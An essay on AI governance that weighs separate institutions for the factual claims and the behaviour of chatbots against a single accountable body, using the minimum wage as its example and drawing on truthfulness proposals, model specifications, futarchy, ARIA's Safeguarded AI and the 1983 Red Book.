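# Separate bodies for facts and for values in AI oversight

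## The two decisions and who makes them now

Anyone who offers an AI chatbot to the public must make two decisions. The first is what the model states as true, and how confidently. The second is how it behaves, including which requests it refuses, when it gives an opinion, and whose interests it weighs. At present the company that builds the model makes both decisions, largely through the same training. A proposal in AI governance would give them to separate institutions, roughly as a statistics office reports the unemployment rate and a parliament decides what to do about it. Hardly anyone would care who made which decision about the boiling point of water, but the proposal gets difficult on a *contested question*, meaning one on which informed people disagree and organised political interests want a particular answer.

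### One question with three parts

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their state should raise the minimum wage.

A good answer to whether the minimum wage should rise has a factual part, which covers how many workers would get a raise, how many would lose jobs or hours, and how the incomes of poor households would change. These effects depend on the size of the rise and on local wages, and economists have argued about the job losses for decades. The value part covers how much a raise for many workers counts against a lost job for a few, and whether the state should interfere in the bargain between employer and worker at all. Employment studies can't settle these questions. The behavioural part is easier to overlook because it concerns the chatbot, not wages. The chatbot can recommend a policy, lay out the considerations without recommending one, add warnings, or decline to answer.

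Some caveats belong to the first part, such as "Studies disagree about the size of the effect", which reports the state of the evidence. Others belong to the last part, such as "this is a personal decision", which is conduct. Even the purely factual part requires somebody to choose an *assertion threshold*, the probability above which the model states a claim as true without a caveat. Suppose the evidence makes it 75% likely that a particular rise would eliminate some jobs. The user would read that the rise will eliminate jobs if the threshold is 70%, but only that it may if the threshold is 90%.

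People seem to want facts from a chatbot much more often than they want a verdict. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only about 0.01% included a request to be told whom or what to vote for. People more often asked questions that would help them make up their own minds, such as where a candidate stands. The 0.01% figure may leave out people who asked for the model's opinion of a policy but not how to vote. Still, it suggests that a model that never gives a political opinion can have plenty of political influence through the facts it selects and how confidently it states them.

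### The steps that shape an answer

A language model first learns from a very large body of text chosen by its developer. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that the model stores a vast amount of information about the world in its parameters at this stage, which people can later retrieve by asking questions. On the minimum wage, the text is likely to include journal articles, newspaper columns and campaign material, and the model learns from all of it, errors included. For example, GPT-3, an early language model, would repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, as Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) note in *Truthful AI*, an early proposal for standards and institutions to govern AI falsehoods. One remedy they suggest is to filter the training text for truthfulness.

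The next stage is *post-training*, which shapes how the model answers and behaves. Typically, human raters, or another model standing in for them, compare possible answers, and the training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The developer writes the raters' instructions, which matter a good deal. Evans and colleagues contrast training on people's judgments of whether a statement is true with training on clicks, which could produce falsehoods that attract readers without the developer noticing. A rater might compare two answers on the minimum wage, one with better figures but a preachy tone, the other with weaker figures but a fairer tone. If the rater simply ranks them, the training rewards the 
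preferred answer's figures and tone together. Experiments are needed to find out whether a developer can change one without changing the other.

Developers also write a *model specification*, a published document on how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's version as its "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, describe it as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. Askell wrote most of the text and Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, with contributions from colleagues, outsiders and several Claude models. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported for Bloomberg that Anthropic uses the document in post-training to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. So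 a handful of authors influence both how the model handles facts and how it behaves, through the same document and the same training.

After a model is released, some control passes to *operators*, the businesses that build products on it. An operator gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users often cannot see. If an association of restaurant owners ran a chatbot on Claude, it could probably have the chatbot argue against a higher minimum wage, because Askell and Carlsmith generally let operators change Claude's default political balance. It could not have the chatbot invent job losses, because operators may not instruct Claude to give false information that could deceive the user. It is less clear whether the chatbot could cite only the studies that found large job losses. That comes close to the selective emphasis that Askell and Carlsmith count as a way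 of creating a false impression, but they exempt openly one-sided work, such as a persuasive essay that the user has asked for.

Many chatbots search the web or a private library before they answer, so their answers depend on what the search returns. Evans and colleagues list retrieval from trusted sources among the ways to make a model more truthful. In practice, the developer or the operator decides which sources to trust, unless the user supplies a document. A library that includes a trade union's research but no employers' research could shift the minimum-wage answer without any change to the model.

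Evaluations come last, though their results feed back into training. OpenAI built a test of political bias from about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded with varying political slants, and scored the answers on five kinds of bias. Its models stayed close to objective on neutral or mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, mostly by voicing personal opinions, covering the sides unequally or escalating the user's charged language. Anthropic ran its own test with prompts across hundreds of political stances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those are older models now, and Anthropic was evaluating its own model, although it published the test so that other developers could rerun it. Both tests measure political slant, so a model could do well on either while giving every user,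 left or right, the same wrong figure for job losses.

The developer controls nearly every step, though it shares control of the system prompt and the choice of sources with operators. Governments have limited influence, for instance through US rules for the models that federal agencies buy.

### What two developers ask of their models

Askell and Carlsmith ask that Claude's confidence match the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this creates tension with "official scientific or government bodies". An outside institution in charge of facts would be such a body, so Claude would not need to adopt its positions. Anthropic would have to rewrite that line before the institution's rulings could bind Claude.

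Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to rightly see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should use neutral terms, stay accurate on sensitive topics, make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and generally avoid unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should try to represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. On the minimum wage, this fairly clearly means giving a range of estimates and the main arguments on each side.

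However, somebody, or some part of the training, has to judge whether economists have reached a consensus on job losses, and the text gives no procedure for this. It also leaves open whether Claude should give its own view on what the state *should* do. The comparison with professionals suggests that Claude should hold back. But the user in the example has asked the question, so an opinion would hardly be unsolicited, and Askell and Carlsmith condemn deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy, which they call "epistemic cowardice". The text therefore also offers some support for answering "on balance, yes".

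OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions run out. The new text is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

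In the February 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI asked the model to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. It classed both as user-level rules, along with the rule against lying. A separate rule barred help with the targeted manipulation of political views. A rule's level matters because OpenAI ranks instructions in a "chain of command" that determines which take priority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with its predecessor and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged. Top-level instructions can come only from the Spec, and users can explicitly override user-level principles. He also quotes a new passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". This suggests leaving the verdict on the minimum wage to the user.

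Both companies mostly ask for what Evans and colleagues call honesty, meaning that a system's statements match its beliefs. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness, meaning that statements match the world, as a public standard, partly because outsiders can check a statement without working out what a machine believes. They also worry that an honesty rule would reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods. Since no system can be right every time, they propose banning *negligent falsehoods*, false statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as likely to be false. An outside institution could apply that test to a claim about job losses much more easily than it could establish what the model "really" believed.

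The company also makes the value choices. The October revision cut back "love humanity" and "be curious", which had each had a whole section. OpenAI described the change as retiring style guidance, and Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Whichever of them is right, OpenAI made the change on its own authority.

### Fact bodies, value bodies and two kinds of separation

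A *fact body* is an institution with authority over which factual claims a model may assert, and with what confidence. A *value body* is an institution with authority over how a model behaves, including its priorities, refusals and treatment of opinion. In the example, the fact body would decide what the model may state about job losses and incomes. The value body would decide whether the model recommends a policy and, if so, how it weighs raises for some workers against job losses for others. It might well decide that the model should leave the weighing to the user, which would also be a value decision.

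For the first of these, Evans and colleagues describe adjudication bodies, which would evaluate particular AI statements when someone challenged them, and certification bodies, which would assess whether a whole system is robustly truthful. Either an industry or a legislature could set the standards. They say the main danger is that political interests could capture these bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda.

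*Conceptual separation* means asking factual and value questions separately, even if the same people answer both. It requires no new institution. A team at one company could first write down its estimate of the job losses, with a confidence level, and only then discuss whether the model should take a side. *Institutional separation* means giving the two kinds of question to different organisations, with different members and mandates. Much of the disagreement is about whether institutional separation adds anything to conceptual separation, or merely turns the argument into one about which organisation should answer which question.

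### Why the power matters now

More than a billion people use AI, and a small number of developers supply most of the models. If one newspaper gets the minimum wage wrong, other newspapers may still get it right, but a developer's choice of assertion threshold applies to every user of its model at once. Askell and Carlsmith make the same point about Claude, which talks with so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing so. Marchal and colleagues add that models often replace a traditional search, so users get a single synthesis where they might once have compared several pages. They also cite emerging research in which models influence people's political beliefs.

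Evans and colleagues expect early truthfulness standards to set precedents, and think the core of them could persist for decades. That is a reason to worry about a few companies setting these standards alone, and equally a reason to be careful about creating an official fact body, whose mistakes could last just as long.

Four positions have formed. The first is to have separate bodies for facts and values. The second is to have one accountable body that keeps the two questions distinct. The third is that facts and values cannot be cleanly divided, and the fourth is that nobody should be an official arbiter of truth. Their supporters disagree about whether people can sort disputed questions into factual and value parts, whether a sound verdict on each part produces a sound decision overall, whether developers can set what a model claims independently of how it behaves, and whether any boundary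 between facts and values survives political pressure.

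## The case for two separate bodies

A labour economist may know better than almost anyone how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but she has no special knowledge of how many lost jobs are too many. The case for two bodies starts from the observation that the people best placed to answer the factual part of a contested question usually have no particular claim to answer the value part. A company that answers both parts on behalf of its model may not be a good choice for either.

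### Why divide the power

In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto for a new form of government, the economist Hanson argues from competence. He thinks that much of the gap in wealth between nations comes from policies that hurt almost everyone in the country, and that some people typically understood those policies beforehand and had good reasons to oppose them. On this view, democracies often fail because they ignore such people. But Hanson doesn't want to put the experts in charge, because they might serve their own interests and would soon stop being the relevant experts. He expects similar problems if they get an official advisory role. That last point counts against staffing a fact body with appointed experts, which his own scheme avoids.

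Legitimacy is a separate argument for having two bodies. If a majority votes that protecting low-paid jobs matters more than raising wages, the losing side has some reason to accept the result, since it had a vote and can try again. But a vote can't settle how many jobs would be lost, because it would only measure public opinion. A degree in economics, meanwhile, gives nobody else a reason to accept its holder's ranking of jobs over wages. An AI developer has a weak claim to decide either question, because nobody elected it and studying labour markets isn't its business.

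Dividing the power might also make it harder to present policy as science. "The evidence shows that the state should raise the minimum wage" sounds like a finding, but it contains an unstated judgment about how much lost jobs matter. People who answer both kinds of question can write that sentence without noticing the judgment. If a fact body with no authority over recommendations published it, anyone could see that the body had overstepped. American scientists proposed a "science court" in the 1970s partly for this reason. Separation also protects factual estimates from policy aims. The team responsible for a chatbot's conduct wants users of all parties to find it fair, so it has a motive to soften an estimate that one party dislikes. If another organisation sets the estimate, the team can still choose the tone in which the chatbot presents the number, but it can't change the number.

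Finally, separate bodies make it easier to tell who made a mistake. Suppose a chatbot recommends the rise, the state adopts it, and twice as many people lose their jobs as the chatbot had stated. If one body made all the decisions, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it misread the evidence or just cared less about jobs. If a fact body had published its estimate in advance, the error would clearly be its own. A fact body can also be scored in a standard way, by checking whether about 80% of the claims to which it gives an 80% probability turn out to be true. A value body has no comparable score, so people who object to its priorities need a way to replace its members. All this assumes that two sound verdicts combine into a sound decision, which a theorem on separate aggregation puts in doubt.

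A single body that kept separate written records for facts and values could probably trace its errors nearly as well as two bodies could. But it would be harder to remove the motive to slant one record to suit the other. The case for separating the institutions, and not only the questions, therefore rests largely on incentives.

### Certification and adjudication

Evans and colleagues described in some detail how a fact body for AI might work. It would certify systems before deployment and rule on complaints about their statements afterwards.

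A certifier would measure how often a whole system states negligent falsehoods and how bad the worst ones are. If a system states a negligent falsehood on one input in a thousand, the certifier needs thousands of inputs to estimate the rate, so it would have to automate some of the checking. The test conversations would also have to resemble real ones. The certifier could also check whether the system's stated probabilities match how often its claims are true, but that isn't sufficient by itself. A system could assign 90% probability to each of nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one, and it would look perfectly calibrated while badly misleading users about the false one.

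Evans and colleagues doubt that any developer can rule out negligent falsehoods on every input. They suggest a weaker worst-case guarantee, that the system never lies to conceal an earlier mistake. The certifier could test this by asking automated follow-up questions whenever the system states a falsehood and checking that the system retracts it.

The certifier also has to be sure that the developer releases the same system it submitted for testing. Evans and colleagues know of no general technical solution unless users can trust some part of the developer's hardware or software, so they fall back on occasional audits with severe penalties for cheating.

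Adjudication starts when someone reports a statement, and it needs a recording of the statement and its context. Its big advantage is that it deals with real conversations, including kinds the certifier failed to imagine. The adjudicator's work has three parts.

*Interpretation* comes first, and Evans and colleagues would keep it apart from the evaluation of truth. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest by volume. The adjudicator would weight each reading by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way, give each reading an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and add up the weighted scores:

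score = (weight₁ × accuracy₁) + (weight₂ × accuracy₂) + …

Suppose 70% of listeners would take "raising the minimum wage doesn't cost jobs" to mean that total employment won't fall, and the other 30% would take it to mean that no worker will lose a job. If the evaluators score the first claim at 0.5 and the second at 0.05, the statement gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.365. If a statement makes several distinct claims, the adjudicator scores each one in the context of those before it. Separating interpretation from evaluation means that all the evaluators assess the same claims. It also lets outsiders see whether a ruling depended on the wording or on the evidence, which matters on charged topics, where people can slip a lot into their account of what a sentence "really" means.

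The evaluators next apply the *ground-truth test*, in which they judge whether the claim is unacceptably likely to be false, given how confidently the system stated it. They may use everything known, including evidence that emerged after the statement.

The *negligence test* is less strict, because an AI system fails it only if it could feasibly have spotted the problem with the information available at the time. Evans and colleagues don't want to adjust the test for how capable the particular system is, since that would reward companies for deploying weak ones. One option is to compare the system with similar ones. If a sales chatbot claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one type, and nearly every other system in that trade would have been more accurate, the claim is negligent. The comparison doesn't work where one company dominates a trade, or where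 every seller has the same reason to exaggerate.

The other option is a benchmark. The fact body trains a varied group of AI systems to predict the evaluators' accuracy scores, with limits on computing resources to keep the comparison fair. A statement counts as negligent only if both the evaluators and the benchmark systems score it below a set threshold. Probabilities are an exception. If the evaluators put a claim at 40%, the benchmark puts it at 70% and the challenged system said 55%, the system was closer to the evaluators' figure than the benchmark was, so it was not negligent. As the fact body updates its benchmark systems, the standard rises without anyone having to rewrite it.

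Doing all this for every sentence would take too much work, so there would be tiers of investigation. Cheap public software would screen anything mildly suspicious. Doubtful cases would go to more careful procedures, and a few would get an exhaustive investigation, perhaps by a panel of specialists or a jury of randomly chosen people with enough time to learn the subject. The lower tiers would be designed to predict what the top tier would decide. If the public trusts the top tier and can check that the lower tiers predict its decisions well, it can trust the whole system without an exhaustive investigation of every case.

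### Two claims about the minimum wage

Evans and colleagues use the minimum wage as one of their examples. They contrast the confident claim "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" with a hedged one, that minimum-wage laws don't seem to reduce employment substantially in most places that have them, though many people disagree with this reading of the evidence.

The evaluators would first interpret what "high" means and whose employment is at issue. They would then face a question they can't settle, because informed people hold contradictory views without either side making an obvious mistake. Evans and colleagues suggest treating overconfident statements on such questions as negligent while allowing sufficiently unconfident ones. The confident claim therefore fails, and it would very likely fail the negligence test as well, since any decent benchmark system would reflect the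 disagreement among economists. The hedged claim passes. "A high minimum wage destroys jobs" fails for the same reason as its opposite, so the fact body can rule on all three statements without taking a side on the minimum wage.

A claim can be too confident even when it is stated as a probability. Someone who says that a wage rise has exactly a 72% chance of reducing employment implies that they have weighed all the evidence and that nobody need look further. The evaluators could reject that as negligent too. The model can still be firm about related questions that have clear answers, such as what economists said in a particular survey. Evans and colleagues compare such a model to a knowledgeable journalist whom users can question about anything.

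This gets a fact body surprisingly far on a contested question, but it moves the political fight to which claims need a hedge. One reader replied to Evans and colleagues that it is often controversial whether a statement is controversial. If organised disagreement is enough to require a caveat, an industry can get one by funding disagreement. If only disagreement among informed people counts, the fact body must decide who is informed. Evans and colleagues note that political pressure does not always mean the evidence is uncertain, and give evolution against intelligent design as an example. A fact body that demanded caveats about evolution would fail even if it endorsed no falsehood.

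Hedges can also mislead. If a model that is normally well informed and direct turns vague about job losses from the minimum wage, many users will infer that the evidence is weaker than it is. Yet Evans and colleagues think that less confidence always makes a statement less likely to count as negligent. They also expect the market to discourage excessive caveats, because users find them irritating. It probably will on topics like the weather, but on the minimum wage a developer might gladly accept irritating some users to stay out of trouble.

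### The missing half, and powerful interests

Evans and colleagues design only a body for facts, so anyone who wants two bodies still has to design the one for values. Their standard covers false statements and would almost never require a system to volunteer information. A chatbot could comply by talking at length about higher wages without ever mentioning job losses, or by refusing to discuss the subject.

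Evans and colleagues acknowledge that politics could compromise the body for facts. In a politicised field, people with influence over appointments might choose sympathetic judges, human or AI. Later rulings might then rely on the early ones as precedent, or on AI systems that the first judges had approved, so a few partisan decisions could influence rulings for a long time. Evans and colleagues also worry that controls on what AI systems state could spread to human speech.

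Evans and colleagues offer what they call preliminary thoughts on how to prevent this. A model should be free to dispute the official view if it flags that it is doing so, for example by first warning that the adjudicators would probably consider its next statement false. The fact body should base its rulings on evidence, not precedent, and keep re-examining them. Several evaluating bodies might be safer than one, which is a reason to run certification and adjudication separately. But more bodies also mean more chances for some group to capture at least one of them, so they also consider decentralised arrangements like Wikipedia or prediction markets.

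The freedom to dissent seems the most useful of these. It limits the damage from a bad ruling on the minimum wage, since users can still learn that a different view exists. It doesn't help much if the value body or the developer decides that a model should never use it. A separate value body does offer some protection, because a faction would have to capture two organisations to control both what a model states and how it behaves. On many questions, though, a faction would benefit from controlling the facts alone.

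### Credible or true

A fact body has to judge a statement against what its evaluators believe after investigating, because it can't compare the statement directly with the world. So it enforces a standard of credibility with the evaluators, and a developer who wants the certificate has a reason to train for that credibility.

This often makes no difference, but it matters when the evaluators share a mistake, especially one that they or the public would hate to give up. A model that contradicts the mistake loses its certificate. A model that repeats it keeps the certificate, gains an official endorsement, and may have to get other things wrong to stay consistent. Training for credibility can also change the form of deception without reducing it. If a restaurant association's chatbot can't invent job losses, it can still cite three accurate findings of large losses and let the user draw the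 conclusion, without any single sentence being negligent.

Evans and colleagues accept a fair amount of this. They use the term "suspected falsehood" because evaluators won't always recognise a real one, and they concede that every mechanism would make errors. They rely on follow-up questions to deal with selective truths. The user can ask the chatbot whether an independent auditor would consider its last few answers misleading, and an outright lie in response would be much easier to penalise. This is a good tool for suspicious users, but people who have just heard three accurate findings from a certified chatbot may have no reason to be suspicious, and the certificate itself will have made them less wary.

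Courts and auditors also enforce credibility with somebody, and most people would rather have them than not, so the objection doesn't rule out a fact body. It does mean that published reasoning and provisional rulings matter more than the panel's prestige, and that a certificate should claim only that a system rarely states egregious falsehoods. The objection arguably also strengthens the case for separation, because if a model's makers will train it to match the evaluators' beliefs, those evaluators should have nothing to gain from a particular policy.

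### When the model knows more than its evaluators

Evans and colleagues want evaluators to understand every important topic at least as well as the systems they assess. If evaluators can't verify a system's claim, they can penalise it, which denies users the benefit of the system's better understanding, or let it through, which leaves the system free to lie. This wasn't a pressing problem in 2021, when they wrote that a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost all questions, but they expected that to change eventually.

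A fact body can no longer safely assume that human experts are right when a model disagrees with them. Suppose a model and a panel of physicists get different answers to a long calculation, and the mistake is in the panel's solution. An adjudicator who relied on the panel would rule that the model's correct answer was false.

The physicists could settle the matter by redoing the calculation. Economists can't do that for the minimum wage, because they disagree about which methods and comparisons to trust, and nobody can rerun a state's economy without the wage rise. If a model's estimate of job losses differs from the expert consensus in 2026, that is weaker evidence against the model than it would have been in 2021. But a good record in physics doesn't show that the model is right about employment, a subject on which its training text is full of campaign material.

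The benchmark test is a weak safeguard against the human evaluators' mistakes. A statement counts as negligent only if the benchmark systems reject it as well, so a strong enough benchmark could rescue a true claim that the evaluators got wrong. But the fact body trains the benchmark systems to predict the evaluators' scores, and the more accurately they do so, the more of the evaluators' mistakes they reproduce.

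Evans and colleagues propose that the fact body could verify how a developer trained a system instead of checking its statements one by one, or could use trusted AI systems to evaluate untrusted ones. The simplest hope is that a model trained to be truthful where humans can check will also be truthful where they can't, but Evans and colleagues consider it very unclear whether this works. Using AI evaluators could also make the fact body less independent. If only a few companies can build a model good enough to judge frontier models, the body may end up relying on the companies it oversees for its evaluators.

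### Futarchy

Hanson would avoid the problem of finding good evaluators by not appointing any. In his proposed system, futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement after the fact, while speculators bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would increase expected welfare. The measure might start from GDP and add things like health, leisure, inequality and the environment. Representatives would debate how much a raise counts against a lost job when they chose the weights, and traders would then estimate how a higher minimum wage would change the total.

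The bets are conditional. One contract would pay out according to national welfare in, say, five years if the wage rise becomes law, and refund everyone if it doesn't. A second contract would pay out on the same measure if the wage rise doesn't become law, and refund everyone if it does. The gap between the two prices is the traders' estimate of the difference in welfare with and without the wage rise.

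Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) shows what such prices could add, using a Maine election. During a scandal, the market probability that a Democratic primary candidate would drop out rose from 9% to 96% within a day, and the party's chance of winning the seat rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point gain by the 0.87 increase in the probability of withdrawal gives about 10.3, so traders apparently thought the candidate was lowering the party's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. This assumes that the scandal affected the party's chance only by making the candidate more likely to withdraw. Conditional contracts would have provided a cleaner estimate, and provided it earlier, before the scandal, when the party could have made better use of it.

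A market needs somebody to measure the outcome, but it doesn't need a judge who understands the topic better than everyone else. An AI system that knew more about wages than any economist could trade on that knowledge, and people who overestimated their expertise would lose money until they stopped. Hanson cites racetrack odds that improve on experts' predictions, orange-juice futures that improve on government weather forecasts, and markets that beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. Evans and colleagues suggest a similar idea on a smaller scale, a subsidised prediction market that both AI systems and their evaluators would treat as a trusted source. In Hanson's examples, though, the outcome arrives fairly soon and nobody has much reason to dispute it. A government that had staked its reputation on the minimum wage would have a strong interest in how official statisticians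 measured welfare five years later.

A more technical objection is that these markets may produce the wrong kind of fact. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders would price welfare *given that* a policy passes, which can differ from the welfare that the policy *causes*. Its main example is a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. Suppose traders believe that the market would approve such a waste only when the economy is strong. Contracts that pay if the bull goes ahead then pay out in good times, so their price rises, and the market approves a statue that makes the country slightly poorer. A trader who priced only the bull's actual effect would lose money. Similarly, a market could reject a useful stimulus package because traders would take approval as a sign of a coming crisis. If traders came to believe that a minimum-wage rise passes only in a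 boom, the price would partly reflect the boom.

Hanson accepts that this bias exists but thinks it is rare when the market itself makes the decision. One proposed fix is to decide a few cases by coin flip, which breaks the link between the policy and the state of the economy in those cases. But if 5% of decisions are random, the correlation shrinks by only 5%. Another fix is to settle bets only in the randomised cases and refund the rest. If 1% of cases are random, and officials otherwise follow the higher price 80% of the time, a contractor could risk almost 160 times the value of a contract on manipulating the price and still expect to profit. The logic seems sound, but nobody knows how large the bias would be in practice. The main real-world evidence comes from an internal market at Ford, where traders were too optimistic about car features that the company might test, and the article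 calls that evidence circumstantial.

The value half has its own difficulty, because a stated goal may really be a means to something else. A reader raised this objection to many of the goals listed in Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy Futurism*, where Hanson imagines a world government that adopts futarchy with long-term goals. People want to stop global warming because of what they expect warming to do, and the markets should test that kind of expectation.

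Hanson's *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013) worked through 33 design issues for futarchy, but no country has tried it. *Futarchy Futurism* reports the first substantial trials, 25 years after Hanson invented the scheme. According to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* (October 2026), decision markets govern $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, organisations that run on blockchain rules and usually let token holders make the decisions. Galaxy is an investment firm with a digital-asset business, so it has some reason to be enthusiastic. Marginal Revolution, which is also sympathetic, says the world is decades behind decision markets, "let alone futarchy".

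These trials provide little evidence about contested questions. Hanson expects early adoption where people already agree on a simple measure of success, such as a share price or the price of a crypto token, which removes most of the argument about values before trading starts. The bronze-bull problem may also matter less in crypto than elsewhere, because a token's price depends heavily on confidence, and a project that signals confidence may actually raise it. Hanson also expects that once futarchy acquires a political image, some people will oppose it just to support their side, whether or not it works.

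### Open Agency Architecture and Safeguarded AI

The computer scientist David Dalrymple proposed a division inside the AI system itself. In his Open Agency Architecture, people and AI tools build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. In a separate process, the people affected specify which outcomes they want and which they refuse to accept. An AI system then looks for a plan, and a verifier uses the world model to check that the plan stays within what those people specified.

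For the minimum wage, the world model would predict jobs, hours and incomes at each possible level. The public, or its representatives, might specify that no more than a certain number of people may lose work for every thousand who get a raise. If the policy went badly, investigators could assign blame clearly by checking whether the model had mispredicted the job losses or the specification had left something out. But people can set limits only on quantities that the model contains. If its builders include employment but leave out how secure people feel in their jobs, they have made a choice about what matters before the public gets a say.

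Dalrymple took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, as the Safeguarded AI programme. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed guardrails for a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. In one call for proposals, now archived on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA sought economists, lawyers and social scientists to help make such systems governable through "representative processes of collective deliberation and decision making". This came closer to a value body than anything Evans and colleagues proposed.

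The programme has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so the agency would stop investing in specialised AI systems and broaden its mathematical toolkit. It cancelled the planned work on a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page now emphasises tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists teams in "sociotechnical integration" alongside the mathematicians. But a demonstration in cybersecurity will mostly test the world model and the proofs. It won't show much about how to write a specification when half the public wants a different one, because hardly anyone disputes that a hospital's computers should keep hackers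 out.

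## The case for one accountable body that keeps the two questions distinct

Suppose a state raises its minimum wage and small rural employers then lay off far more people than expected. Voters will want to know who is responsible. If a legislature chose the policy and a separate fact body supplied the forecast, the legislature can say it relied on the official figure. The fact body can reply that it estimated the effect on a typical employer and never recommended anything. A single body could instead answer both questions, record the answers separately, and take responsibility for the outcome.

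### Responsibility, relevance and blame

People who answer for a decision have good reason to want control over what informs it. A governor who must accept another institution's estimate of job losses can't fairly be blamed when the estimate is wrong. She will probably also commission a second estimate from people she trusts, leaving the state with two official numbers and an argument about which to use.

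Facts also have to fit the decision. A legislature choosing between $15 and $18 an hour, perhaps with an exemption for small firms, needs estimates for those options. If somebody proposes phasing in the rise over three years, the legislature needs new estimates. A fact body with its own programme of work may have a good report that covers only the average effect of past rises. A chatbot faces the same problem with each user, because a café owner and a state senator who ask about the minimum wage need different facts.

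Separate bodies make errors easier to trace, as their supporters argue, when only one body has made a mistake, but some failures come from the two bodies' decisions combined. For example, a fact body might let a model state that most studies find small job losses, provided it adds that losses may be larger in low-wage areas. The value body wants short answers, so the model learns to put that caveat behind a "read more" link, which a café owner in a poor county never clicks. Both bodies have followed their mandates, and each can blame the other. A single body could have made the same mistake, but it would have nobody else to blame and could fix the problem without negotiating.

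AI developers already have this kind of joint control, since the same company writes the specification and trains the model. But they have little accountability to anyone outside the company.

### The Red Book

The best-known defence of a single body came out of a dispute over how to regulate substances suspected of causing cancer. In the late 1970s, US regulators faced heavy criticism over saccharin, nitrites in food and other substances, and critics suspected them of deciding what to ban and then shaping the science to fit. An industry group, the American Industrial Health Council, wanted a central panel of scientists whose findings regulators would have to presume valid unless rebutted. A bill in Congress went further and proposed something close to a fact body for chemicals, a National Science Council of 15 full-time scientists whose rulings on disputed scientific questions would bind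 the agencies.

Congress requested the study that became the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. The study's 14 committee members included academics, company scientists and a health specialist from the car workers' union. They distinguished *risk assessment*, which estimates how much harm a substance does, from *risk management*, which decides what to do about it. In the chapter *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, they compared four ways to organise the work.

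| Arrangement | Who assesses the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | The unit that also drafts the regulations | The health standards directorate of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) |
| Separation inside an agency | A different office in the same agency | The Carcinogen Assessment Group at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Separation between organisations | An outside institution or expert panel | The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which assessed workplace hazards for OSHA |
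| Scientific review | Usually the agency, with outside scientists checking its work | The EPA's Scientific Advisory Panel on pesticides |

NIOSH and OSHA came closest to a permanent pair of bodies, and the arrangement worked badly. Congress created both in 1970 and expected them to cooperate closely, but put them in different departments. By May 1982 NIOSH had sent OSHA documents on nearly 100 subjects, and relatively few had led to a standard. Before 1976 OSHA had little or no say in which subjects NIOSH chose, so the research didn't match what OSHA was trying to regulate. A court then told OSHA to review for itself all the studies behind a proposed standard. OSHA hired its own health scientists, and the government ended up with two institutions assessing workplace risks.

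Other outside bodies did better. Over nine years, 17 expert panels reviewed 722 ingredients in over-the-counter medicines for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They met in public and explained their reasons at length, and manufacturers accepted almost all their judgments about safety. The committee attributed this partly to the panels' credibility, but also to their slow pace, which gave companies time to adapt, and to how rarely they had threatened a major product. That last reason matters for contested questions, because somebody usually has a lot to lose from the answer.

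Agreement on the facts didn't always produce agreement on policy. In 1980 a panel of 16 government scientists concluded that inhaled formaldehyde causes cancer in animals. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned formaldehyde foam insulation partly because of that finding, while the EPA and OSHA declined to act. The committee thought these different responses were reasonable, since the agencies dealt with different exposures under different laws. But it also noted that the panel had reported shortly before a presidential election that signalled big changes in policy at the EPA and OSHA.

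The record of integrated agencies wasn't reassuring. In 1979 the FDA announced planned action against nitrite before its own scientists could evaluate the most important data, which is what critics of a single body fear.

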